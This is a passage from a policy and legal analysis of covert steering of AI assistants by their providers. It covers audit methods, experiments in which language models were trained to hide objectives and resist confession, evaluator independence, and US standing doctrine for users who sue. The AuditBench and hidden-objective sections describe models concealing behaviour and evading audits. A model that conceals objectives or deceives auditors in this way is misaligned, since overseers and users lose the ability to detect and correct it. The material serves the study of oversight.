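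If the preference comes from training, the evaluator needs the training data and the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. It can compare versions from before and after each round of training to find when the preference appeared, and then read the examples from that round. Several thousand conversations commissioned by the provider in which the assistant praises brand A would be very strong evidence that the preference was deliberate. The weights alone would be weaker evidence, because a model that came to favour brand A through web reviews in its training data may look much the same inside as one trained to favour it because a sponsor paid.

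Contracts, meeting notes and interviews with staff can show who wanted the preference and why. Staff may lie, or may never have heard about the deal, so an evaluator has to check what they say against the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends interviews partly because they can also reveal where a company's practice departs from its written policy.

That paper proposes four levels of audit for the companies that build the most capable models. The lowest takes a few weeks, relies mainly on querying the model, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next takes months, costs at least $1 million, and adds internal documents, samples of logs and interviews with several departments. At both levels the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the two highest levels are designed to catch such deception. In January 2026 Brundage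 and colleagues thought that the cheaper of these might be feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

Providers hide covert steering deliberately, so the kinds of audit feasible in 2026 would not rule it out even if they found nothing. An evaluator with a specific suspicion has a better chance of detecting it than one inspecting a whole company. For example, an evaluator could search six months of system prompts for one brand's name in an afternoon, provided the company hands over the real prompts.

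### Experiments with hidden objectives

Researchers have tested auditors by training a model to hide something and seeing who finds it. The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the graders. Finally, they trained it not to admit to this objective.

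Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tricked the model into revealing things, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into parts that people can label.

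The experiment involved only four teams and one model, so it cannot show how much of a team's success came from its access and how much from its skill. The training data also contained documents that described the flaws outright. A provider that wanted to favour a sponsor would be very unlikely to leave such documents in the data, though the data would still have to include the examples that taught the model the preference.

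In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. Several of the behaviours resemble covert steering: one model promoted itself, one subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways and trained models to conceal it in two ways, producing 56 models. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if any of them was correct.

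| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including its own system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |

The three more successful methods don't require the weights, but an ordinary user of a consumer app cannot normally use them. They helped the auditor find behaviours that appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and the auditor rarely discovered this by chatting with it. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, it wrote as fictional users who worked at Anthropic, because many such users had appeared in its training. The auditor then identified the behaviour in 15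 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The same method might expose a model that favours a sponsor.

Tools that examine the model's internal workings did less well than the 2025 experiment might suggest. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger concealment training, success averaged only 22.2 per cent across all the tools, and the internal tools slightly lowered the success rate. One internal technique, meant to make a model more honest, often made it confess to faults it did not have, so a chatbot's confession is poor evidence against its provider.

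Chat alone was enough to find the self-promoting models reliably, because they promoted themselves in ordinary answers. But it succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts on one type of model that opposed AI regulation, while other tools raised this to as many as 15. An outside group therefore has a fair chance of finding a bias that affects everyone, but a much poorer chance if the bias depends on a particular bill or customer. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a similar result: auditors who could only question a model missed its hidden loyalty to a politician unless they knew whom it favoured, whereas inspecting the training data revealed it.

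These rates could underestimate how well a real audit would do, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger auditor would probably do better. They could also be too high, because the auditor knew that each model was hiding something, and researchers who implant a behaviour quickly may leave clearer traces than a company that builds it in over months.

### Matching the audited model to the one people use

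An evaluator may examine one version of an assistant while the public uses another. The provider can change the model, the system prompt, the filters, the search sources, the memory, and the rules for assigning users to models. It can make some of these changes only for certain users or at certain times of day. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mismatch configuration drift, and report that providers sometimes switch to weaker models without notice when their systems are overloaded. These mismatches can arise without bad faith, but a provider that wanted to mislead an auditor could recognise the auditor's account and serve it a less steered version.

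Computer scientists have developed tests that try to identify a model from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider may advertise one model but serve a smaller one, a compressed one, or one with extra training. Extra training matters most for steering, and current tests handle it badly. According to *CertClaim* (2026), some methods compare the service with the advertised model in a single configuration, so an honest change of settings looks like a substitution. Others can accept a modified copy as the original because it still resembles the original more than it resembles any other model. An assistant with a little extra training in favour of brand A might therefore pass. Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually see only the user interface and control neither the prompts nor the internal logging, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel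 Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out.

Records from the provider would help more. The provider could assign a version number to every combination of weights, prompt, filters and routing rules, keep a copy of each, and attach the number to each answer. A user with a complaint could then show which version produced the answer, and an evaluator could examine that version months later. Publishing prompts is easier, and xAI promised to do so after the "white genocide" episode, but outsiders need a way to check that the published prompt is the one in use. They can ask the assistant to print its prompt, but this is a rough check, and the provider can instruct the assistant to refuse.

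Technical attestation would make such records harder to fake. The auditor examines the model and prompt files and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The provider then runs the files in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip, which computes the hash of whatever it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the two hashes match, the audited files are the ones running. A match does not show that the files are fair, and it does not cover search results or advertisements added to the conversation later. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried a system that uses secure enclaves to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in public use.

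Until providers offer something like this, an audit report is evidence only about the version tested, on the dates it was tested. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when the system changes materially. The February 2025 instruction to Grok shows that, for steering, a one-line change to the prompt should count as material.

### Who chooses, pays and can silence the evaluator

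The provider usually decides who gets inside access, and on what terms. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. This was generous by the field's standards, but the list includes no training data and no record of what ChatGPT was showing its users. In return, METR (2026) signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the assessment.

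METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and the check did not lead it to change its conclusions. But METR, to its credit, also told readers that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any finding about risk that rested on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In a steering case, the most important conclusion, that the provider took money to favour a product, would almost certainly depend on non-public information.

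A provider can also limit what the evaluator looks at. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on an earlier model, gpt-oss, OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope. METR is freer than most evaluators because it is funded by donations, but it still relies on AI companies for access and free use of their models, which they could withdraw. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a general problem. Evaluators may avoid findings that could jeopardize future access, the contracts are mostly confidential, and some companies do not name the evaluators they use.

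Financial auditing has struggled with the same conflict for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors in other fields often treat 10 or 15 per cent of revenue from one client as the danger mark, but AI evaluators would find it hard to stay below that because so few companies build frontier models. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that these companies pay into a common fund, starting with members of their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. That would stop any one company from paying its own evaluator, but someone outside the industry would still need to choose the evaluators. *Audit Cards* (2025) suggests a more modest reform, that every evaluation come with a statement of how the company selected and paid the evaluator and what access it gave.

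An evaluator's right to publish findings about covert steering probably matters more than who pays the evaluator, because users can give less weight to a report the provider paid for but can't use one that is never published.

### What evaluators look for

Few evaluators with inside access appear to look for undisclosed interests. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release, and developers have fixed problems that the two bodies found. But Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders who receive non-public information concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on whether the model itself tends to deceive people. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue.

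A partial exception is CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI reported that these models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The evaluation tested whether the models favoured a political interest, but the American government has its own reasons to publicise such a result, and CAISI could not tell from the counts whether anyone had trained the models to do this.

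The auditing proposals of 2026 do not fill the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, launched in January to argue that AI companies should not assess their own work. It had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. AVERI is a think tank that promotes auditing and does not itself examine suspicious chatbots. The framework that Brundage published with colleagues at dozens of organisations covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence. A provider that secretly favours a sponsor doesn't fit any of these categories well, because the assistant is behaving as the provider intended.

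Under the same framework, auditors would also verify companies' claims about safety and security. Extending this to claims about commercial influence would be a small step. OpenAI's promise that advertisers will not change ChatGPT's answers is specific enough that an auditor could check it, given access to the prompts, the logs and the advertising system.

American states have begun to write AI audits into law. In September 2026 California adopted a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Illinois requires an audit of AI developers, but Bramwell argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the profession needed to carry it out does not yet exist. The Transparency Coalition expects such auditors to check safety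 protocols and legal compliance (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Compliance could in principle include consumer law, but an auditor whose main task is assessing catastrophic risk has little reason to check an assistant's advice on products such as vacuum cleaners.

A badly designed audit could make complaints harder, because a provider with a safety certificate could show it to a court or customer asking about something the auditor never examined. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns that a poor system might "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

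Most of those who now test deployed assistants for political or commercial leanings are outsiders, such as NewsGuard, the Oversight Board and university researchers. They test the assistants by asking them questions, and many do so without the provider's permission.

### Testing without permission

Evaluators who test an assistant without the provider's permission risk breaking its terms of service. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's terms prohibited users from automatically extracting ChatGPT's output, which is the practical way to run thousands of trials through the app. The most likely penalty is losing the account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using data from volunteers to study political advertising, and said they had broken its rules on data collection.

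American researchers have also feared prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and prosecutors could argue that anyone who breaks a website's terms does so. University researchers challenged the Act in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). They wanted to create fake employers and job seekers on recruitment sites to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated, but the sites' terms prohibited fake accounts. A federal court in Washington, DC decided that breaking such terms is not, by itself, a crime under the Act. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution.

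That ruling does not bind other courts, but the Supreme Court moved in the same direction a year later. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) it held that a police officer had not violated the Act by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use it. It left open whether written terms alone can limit authorisation. A tester who asks an assistant questions from an ordinary account therefore runs little risk of prosecution, but the risk is much greater for someone who gets around a technical block. In either case, the provider can still sue for breach of contract.

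*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing what they find. It also proposes that providers protect those researchers' accounts, either by letting independent institutions vouch for the researchers or by offering a fair appeal against suspension. A promise not to sue would do little for a group whose account was suspended partway through a test.

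*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) adds a system for reporting flaws. Testers would use a standard form, providers would run programmes to receive the reports, and a coordinating body would pass them on to other companies whose systems might have the same flaw. This would work well for steering that the provider did not intend, such as the promotional instructions that Microsoft found in links. It is less promising when the provider is responsible, because the report goes first to the company that is hiding the steering. In that case, testers would need freedom to publish and a safe harbour that covers tests for paid or political bias as well as for physical danger. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours if testers follow established good practice.

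### Why someone else must bring the complaint

An evaluator that discovers steering has usually suffered no loss from it. It did not buy a worse product because of the steering, and if it paid for a subscription to test the assistant, it can hardly claim that the provider deceived it. The researchers in *Sandvig* had standing only because they risked prosecution for their own tests, since any discrimination they found would have harmed job seekers rather than the researchers themselves.

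American housing law shows that a legislature can give testers standing. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a company that had falsely told her it had no flats available. She had never intended to rent one, but the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information about housing. No comparable federal statute covers the answers of AI assistants.

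The evaluator must therefore take its findings to a customer who lost money, a rival business, a public authority or a consumer organisation. Whoever receives them will need the exact questions, the raw answers, the dates, and whatever identifies the assistant's version. A summary such as "the model favours brand A" will not be enough once the provider's lawyers ask for the evidence behind it.

Uninvited testers are free to hand all this over, but they seldom have proof of intent. A contracted evaluator may have that proof and be unable to share it, because it came from the confidential records that the provider can keep out of the published report. An American court can generally order the evaluator to produce its evidence despite a private confidentiality agreement, but someone with standing must first bring a case and find out that the evaluation took place.

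## Injury: when a user may sue

A user can sue over covert steering in an American federal court only if it caused her concrete, personal harm. Lost money usually counts, but a changed political opinion usually doesn't. Even a user who lost money may fail, because she has to connect the loss to something the provider hid, and she has to make a plausible case for that connection before a judge will order the provider to hand over its records.

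### The three-part test

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", and judges have derived the law of standing from those words. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the test in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The plaintiff must show an injury in fact that is concrete, particular to her, and actual or imminent. She must also show that the defendant likely caused the injury and that a court could likely redress it.

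If an assistant recommends a sponsored flight for $400 and leaves out a suitable one for $210, a user who books the sponsored flight has lost $190, and a judgment for that amount would redress the loss. Causation is harder to show. The provider can reply that the assistant recommended the airline because it is famous or appears often in the training text, or that the user chose the flight for its departure time. If an outside company planted the recommendation in the assistant's memory, that company may be the better defendant, because the provider did not do the steering.

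At the start of a case, the plaintiff can rely on her allegations of injury, but she later needs evidence, and at trial she must prove the injury. She must also show standing separately for each remedy. If she overpaid once, she can ask for the money back, but she can seek an order against future steering only if she faces a real and imminent risk of being steered again.

That second requirement is a problem for a user who has discovered the steering, because she can stop trusting the assistant. A shopper faced a similar problem in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), where she said that wipes were falsely labelled "flushable". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, let her seek a court order because she still wanted such wipes and could not rely on the label. A subscriber who still wants shopping advice could make the same argument, although some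 other appeals courts have been less receptive to it.

### What counts as concrete harm

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a people-search website whose profile wrongly described him as married, wealthy and holding a graduate degree. He relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets consumers claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a financial loss. The Supreme Court decided that he could sue over a violation of the Act only if the error had also harmed him in some real way. A wrong postcode, for example, might harm nobody. The case went back to the Ninth Circuit, which found the errors about Robins serious enough.

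In *TransUnion*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea to a large group. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and it flagged the matches on their credit reports. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of his flag, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The Court held, five to four, that only 1,853 of them had standing over the misleading flags, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to other businesses during the period at issue. The Court compared the other 6,332 people's flags, which had stayed in a database, to an insulting letter kept in a desk drawer.

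By the same reasoning, a line in a system prompt that favours brand A does no legal harm to a user who only wants help with algebra, and probably none to one who asks about vacuum cleaners but buys nothing.

The majority also remarked that many of the 6,332 would first learn they were "injured" when a cheque arrived. It was describing people who had only faced a risk of harm, whereas a user steered into overpaying for a flight has lost money even if she never notices the steering.

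Justice Thomas, dissenting, objected that Congress had judged these violations serious enough to deserve redress. The majority feared that accepting Congress's judgment would let it authorise almost anyone to sue over almost any violation, and hand law enforcement to private lawyers who do not answer to the public. The majority's view limits what new legislation could do for users. If Congress promised every user $500 for each undisclosed advertisement, a user who had ignored the advertisement might still be unable to collect in federal court.

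The U.S. Supreme Court's *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) is more generous, since it gave standing to a Black housing tester who did not intend to rent an apartment. Her white colleague had no standing as a tester because the company had told him the truth. Her claim as a tester still failed because she had missed the law's 180-day deadline.

Volunteers who run paired tests on an assistant could not easily establish standing as the tester in *Havens* did. No statute gives them a right to truthful answers, and a steered answer can be true in every sentence. It is also unclear how much of *Havens* remains good law after *TransUnion*. The Supreme Court agreed to consider tester standing again in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, but in 2023 it found the case moot and did not decide the question.

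The testers in *Havens* worked for a housing nonprofit, and the Court let the nonprofit sue too, because the alleged discrimination had diverted resources from its counselling work. A consumer group would likewise need to show that the steering had damaged services it already provided. The cost of investigating a chatbot would not be enough, because the Court warned in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing through its own spending.

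### The injuries a user could plead

The most natural complaint is that the steering led the user to a worse purchase, and courts readily accept lost money as an injury. The user must still say what she bought, what she would have bought instead, and what the difference cost her. Two Californians who sued Amazon over its "buy box", the panel that lets shoppers quickly add an item to their cart, could not do this. They alleged that Amazon's algorithm favoured its own goods, and those of sellers who used its shipping service, even when others charged less for the same product (MediaPost, *Amazon Won't Face Lawsuit Over 'Buy Box,' Judge Confirms*). The judge dismissed the first version of their suit. According to Retail Systems' *Amazon prevails in US consumer lawsuit over product listings*, they had not identified specific purchases they would have made differently, or cheaper alternatives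 they could have bought.

The judge gave the Amazon shoppers another chance, and they lost again in January 2025. Riley (2025) reported in *Amazon Shoppers' 'Buy Box' Suit Tossed For Good* that the suit failed this time because no reasonable customer would take the box to show the lowest price. Users of an AI assistant could do better on this point. A store promises very little by where it puts a button on a page, but OpenAI has told ChatGPT's users that advertisers will not change its answers, and a reasonable person could rely on that.

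The first point would remain a problem because a saved conversation shows what the assistant recommended but not what it left out. The user would have to reconstruct which flights were available at the time.

Amazon's customers have had more success with a different theory. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Buyers Secure Class Certification in Pricing Policy Case* (2025) describes a complaint about rules that stopped sellers from charging less on other sites. If such rules raised prices across the marketplace, every buyer overpaid no matter what she bought, and no buyer has to prove that a ranking changed her choice.

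A paying subscriber can try a similar claim about the subscription itself. She paid, say, $20 a month for advice she believed was honest, and received advice with a hidden sponsor. On this theory she lost money when she paid, even if she never followed a recommendation. I think this is the strongest claim available to ordinary users, because it doesn't depend on what each of them would otherwise have bought.

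Users have already brought similar suits against AI companies. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* describes a proposed class action by two users who say that Perplexity, an AI search company, sold fixed-term contracts and then "dramatically" cut the service partway through, without notice. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes another suit, in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of conversations. Neither suit concerns steering, but the second shows that users will sue over an alleged practice they could not have seen in their own chats.

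The subscription theory also has weaknesses. The subscriber needs a promise, or at least a fair expectation, that the provider broke, and she may struggle to put a dollar value on her loss. Anthropic expected its original hidden restriction on Fable 5 to affect only a tiny share of traffic, so most subscribers would have received almost everything they paid for. A small loss is enough for standing, but a subscriber may have trouble finding a lawyer to take the case.

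Paying for a service also doesn't let a user bring every kind of claim. Amazon Prime subscribers sued the company under antitrust law, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2025 that they had suffered no antitrust injury in the market they described (A&O Shearman, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal Of Antitrust Claims Against Amazon Over Fulfillment Services*, 2025). Users who dislike steering will usually do better with consumer or contract law.

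Withheld information alone is a much weaker injury. In *TransUnion*, class members also complained that the company had sent them information in the wrong format. There was no evidence that anyone but Ramirez had opened the mailings, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that an informational injury with no adverse effects does not give standing. It distinguished earlier cases about laws that entitle every member of the public to certain information. A user who never learned that an airline had paid for its place in an answer therefore needs to show what she did as a result. If she booked the airline's flight and paid more, the missing disclosure helps explain her loss.

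A changed political belief is the injury least likely to support a suit. People have long used dubious means to change each other's politics, and American courts have not traditionally awarded damages to those who were persuaded. It is also hard to see how a court could remedy the change, since a refund would not restore the user's earlier opinion. *TransUnion* mentions interference with free speech as a possible concrete harm, but the Constitution protects speech against the government, and xAI is a private company.

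Government involvement would remove that obstacle, but the user would then have to trace the steering to the government. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social-media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court found that they lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and the users could not trace particular removals to the officials. A user who suspected that an official had pressured a chatbot's provider would face the same difficulty, probably with less evidence.

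Political steering that prevents someone from voting is an exception. If an assistant deliberately gave some voters the wrong polling date and one of them stayed at home as a result, she lost her vote, which courts recognise as an injury apart from any effect on her opinions.

Free users have fewer of these claims because they can't say they overpaid for a subscription. A free user who bought the $400 flight has the same injury in fact as a paying user, but her money went to the airline, not the provider, which can make a refund harder to get. Some plaintiffs have argued that users of free services give up personal data in exchange for the service, and judges in California have disagreed about whether losing data counts as losing property. This gap is unfortunate because a provider has more reason to sell influence over users who bring in no subscription revenue.

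### Many victims, none of them provable

A court usually requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused her loss. Covert steering can harm many people even when none of them can show this. Numbers from the book-choice experiment by Salvi and colleagues can illustrate the problem.

Out of 1,000 shoppers, about 268 would choose a sponsored book if the chatbot merely placed those books first. That number rises to 612 if the chatbot openly persuades them and to 407 if it conceals the persuasion. Concealed persuasion therefore moves at least 139 people to sponsored books, but nobody can tell which of the 407 would have chosen one anyway.

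The probability of causation is the chance that a given person who chose a sponsored book would not have done so without the steering. If the steering put nobody off the sponsored books, it is:

(rate with steering − rate without it) ÷ rate with steering

This gives (61.2 − 26.8) ÷ 61.2, or about 56 per cent, for open persuasion and (40.7 − 26.8) ÷ 40.7, or about 34 per cent, for concealed persuasion. So the average shopper whom the chatbot openly persuaded could just about meet the legal standard, but the average victim of the concealed campaign could not, even though that campaign would have diverted 139,000 purchases over a million shoppers.

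The probability exceeds one half only when steering more than doubles the rate. When families sued over birth defects they blamed on the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, the Ninth Circuit likewise wanted statistical evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk (*Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, 1995). The rule perversely favors providers who steer gently, because gentler steering is both harder to notice and harder to win damages for.

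Much depends on the choice of baseline:

| Rate without the steering | Open persuasion (61.2%) | Concealed persuasion (40.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, sponsored books first: 26.8% | 56% | 34% |
| Search, sponsored books first: 22.4% | 63% | 45% |
| Chance: 20% | 67% | 51% |

The chat baseline isolates the effect of persuasion, because the sponsored books came first in that version too. It suits a plaintiff who objects only to what the chatbot wrote. If she objects to the whole promotion, including the order of the books, the fairer comparison is a chatbot that favours no books. The experiment had no such version, so the best substitute is the 20 per cent expected by chance. The search baseline also changes the shopping interface, so it is the least useful of the three.

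With a 20 per cent baseline, the victim of concealed persuasion reaches 51 per cent and might win, but sampling error alone means that figure could be anywhere from about 44 to 56 per cent. The 56 per cent for open persuasion could be anywhere from roughly 48 to 63 per cent once the error in both rates is included. Both ranges include 50 per cent, so a judge who treats it as a strict cutoff would be deciding cases on experimental noise.

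The percentages in the table also assume that the steering put nobody off, which makes them lower bounds. Some people may react against a pushy chatbot and avoid a book they would otherwise have chosen. If the concealed campaign put off 50 of the 268, only 218 of the 407 would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. The steering would then have moved the other 189, raising the probability from 34 to 46 per cent. The probability would pass one half if the campaign put off about 65 people. A plaintiff could argue that the true figure is higher than the table shows, but she would need evidence that people did react this way.

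These are averages, and a plaintiff can bring evidence about herself. Someone who asked for the cheapest flight and was not told about it has a much stronger case than the average suggests, while someone who had already named the sponsored airline has a weaker one. She must also show a loss. The participants in the experiment spent no money of their own on the books they chose, and the sponsored books were no worse on average, so even those the chatbot diverted may not have lost anything a court would recognise.

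### Obstacles before trial

American plaintiffs can demand a defendant's internal documents, which in a steering case would include prompts, logs and advertising contracts, but normally only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. To survive, the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused telephone companies of conspiring to stay out of each other's territory. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint because ordinary self-interest explained the companies' behaviour just as well as a conspiracy did.

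A paired test that finds a preference for brand A has the same weakness, since the brand's fame would explain the preference as well as a payment would. A leaked prompt would make the complaint much more plausible. If the user alleges fraud, federal rules also require her to give specifics, such as which statements misled her and when. The rules let her allege the provider's intent in general terms, which helps somewhat because intent is the hardest part for her to observe.

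California, where many providers have their headquarters, also requires private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law to have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Voters added this requirement in 2004; before then, anyone could sue on behalf of the public. The state's highest court read the requirement fairly generously in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), holding that a shopper who bought a lock because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money even if the lock worked. A subscriber who relied on a promise of unbiased answers could make the same argument. California's other main consumer statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, protects people who buy or lease goods or services, so it excludes most free users.

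State courts do not have to apply the federal standing test, so a user with a weak injury may have a better chance there. That doesn't help much in California if she hasn't lost money or property.

Small losses are worth suing over only if many users sue together, and the Ninth Circuit has made that harder. *Healy v. Milliman, Inc* (2026) held that in a class action for damages, unnamed as well as named members must show standing at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. They may use circumstantial evidence, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Confirms All Members of a Certified Damages Class Must Establish* (2026). Logs showing which users received the steered answers would help. But where the probability of causation is 34 per cent, logs would not show which of those users would have chosen differently without the steering.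 A class of subscribers who all paid the same price after the same promise would find it easier to show standing.

The provider's terms may stop users from forming a class. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions, unless the user opted out within 30 days of opening the account. Google's general terms, by contrast, sent disputes to court. The Supreme Court upheld class-action waivers like OpenAI's in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), although few people will go to arbitration alone over a sum as small as the one in that case, $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free.

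An arbitrator does not have to apply the federal standing test, so a user could in theory win in arbitration with an injury that would not give her standing in federal court. Any award would normally go only to her. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), California's highest court held that a contract, including its arbitration clause, cannot take away a consumer's right to seek an order protecting the public from future deception. A single ChatGPT user who had lost money herself could try to use this ruling to stop a steering campaign.

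Users are especially likely to miss the deadline to sue when the wrong is secret. California allows four years for a claim under its unfair competition law and three for fraud. The fraud period starts when the plaintiff discovered, or should have discovered, the facts. More generally, courts can suspend a time limit while a defendant fraudulently conceals its conduct, if the plaintiff was reasonably diligent and can explain how she eventually found out. A provider that instructed its model to deny having sponsors would have trouble arguing that users sued too late. But once newspapers report the steering, a judge may decide that everyone should have known, and users who missed the story could run out of time.

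### Whether secrecy excuses missing proof

The user's basic complaint is that she can't prove her injury without evidence that only the provider holds. The Supreme Court heard almost the same complaint in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) and rejected it. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights researchers had challenged a 2008 law that expanded surveillance of foreigners abroad. They regularly spoke to the kind of people the government might monitor, and some had begun travelling to meet them in person.

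By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because interception of their communications was not "certainly impending". They could not show that the government would target their contacts. Even if it did, it might use some other legal power, so the harm might not come from the law they were challenging. Their travel costs did not give them standing either, because people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only fear. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked whether the government might tell the judge privately whom it was monitoring, but the majority replied that the plaintiffs had to prove their own standing. The majority also said that the possibility that nobody else could sue did not give the plaintiffs standing.

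Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought common sense was enough. The government had the motive and the means to listen to these people, and it had already intercepted thousands of calls involving one lawyer's client. He asked whether a court would turn away homeowners because their risk of a flood was only 60 per cent, not 90.

A user who shows that her assistant favours brand A may still not know whether a sponsor's payment or the training text is responsible, just as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* could not know which legal power the government would use. But she is better placed than they were, because her loss may already have happened, in which case she doesn't have to predict it. The Court also said that it is especially strict about standing when a plaintiff asks it to strike down the actions of another branch of government, and a user suing a software company isn't asking for that.

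Leaks can change whether plaintiffs have standing. A few months after *Clapper*, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed a secret order that required Verizon to give the government its customers' telephone records. When Verizon customers sued over that separate programme, a federal appeals court in New York found in 2015 that they had standing, because the order showed that the government had collected their records. A leaked system prompt could likewise help establish standing for everyone who used an assistant while the prompt was in force, at least if it changed the answers they relied on.

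The European Court of Human Rights allows people to challenge secret surveillance without proof that they were monitored. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open letters and tap telephones without always telling the targets afterwards. The lawyers could not show that anyone had monitored them, but the court heard their case because a state could otherwise escape review by keeping its surveillance secret. They lost because the court found the German safeguards adequate.

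*Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) clarified when a person can challenge a secret surveillance system. Roman Zakharov, an editor, complained that Russian telephone companies had to install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. The court first asked whether the law could affect him, and found that it could because it applied to everyone who used the telephone networks. It then asked whether he had an effective remedy in Russia. If a country offers no such remedy, a person can complain about the system without showing that he is at any particular risk. Otherwise, he must show that something about his situation puts him at risk of surveillance. The court found that Zakharov had no effective remedy and ruled in his favor.

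This approach would suit steering that affects every user of an assistant. But in both cases the applicants could point to a published law, and only its use against them was secret. Users of a covertly steered assistant often don't know there is anything to challenge. Anthropic's original policy for Fable 5 is the nearest equivalent, because the company had announced that it would weaken some answers and users could not tell which. *Klass* would help those users if Anthropic were a government, but the Strasbourg court hears complaints only against states. After trying the courts at home, a European user could at most argue in Strasbourg that her own country had failed to protect her.

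## Lost business: when a competitor or trading partner may sue

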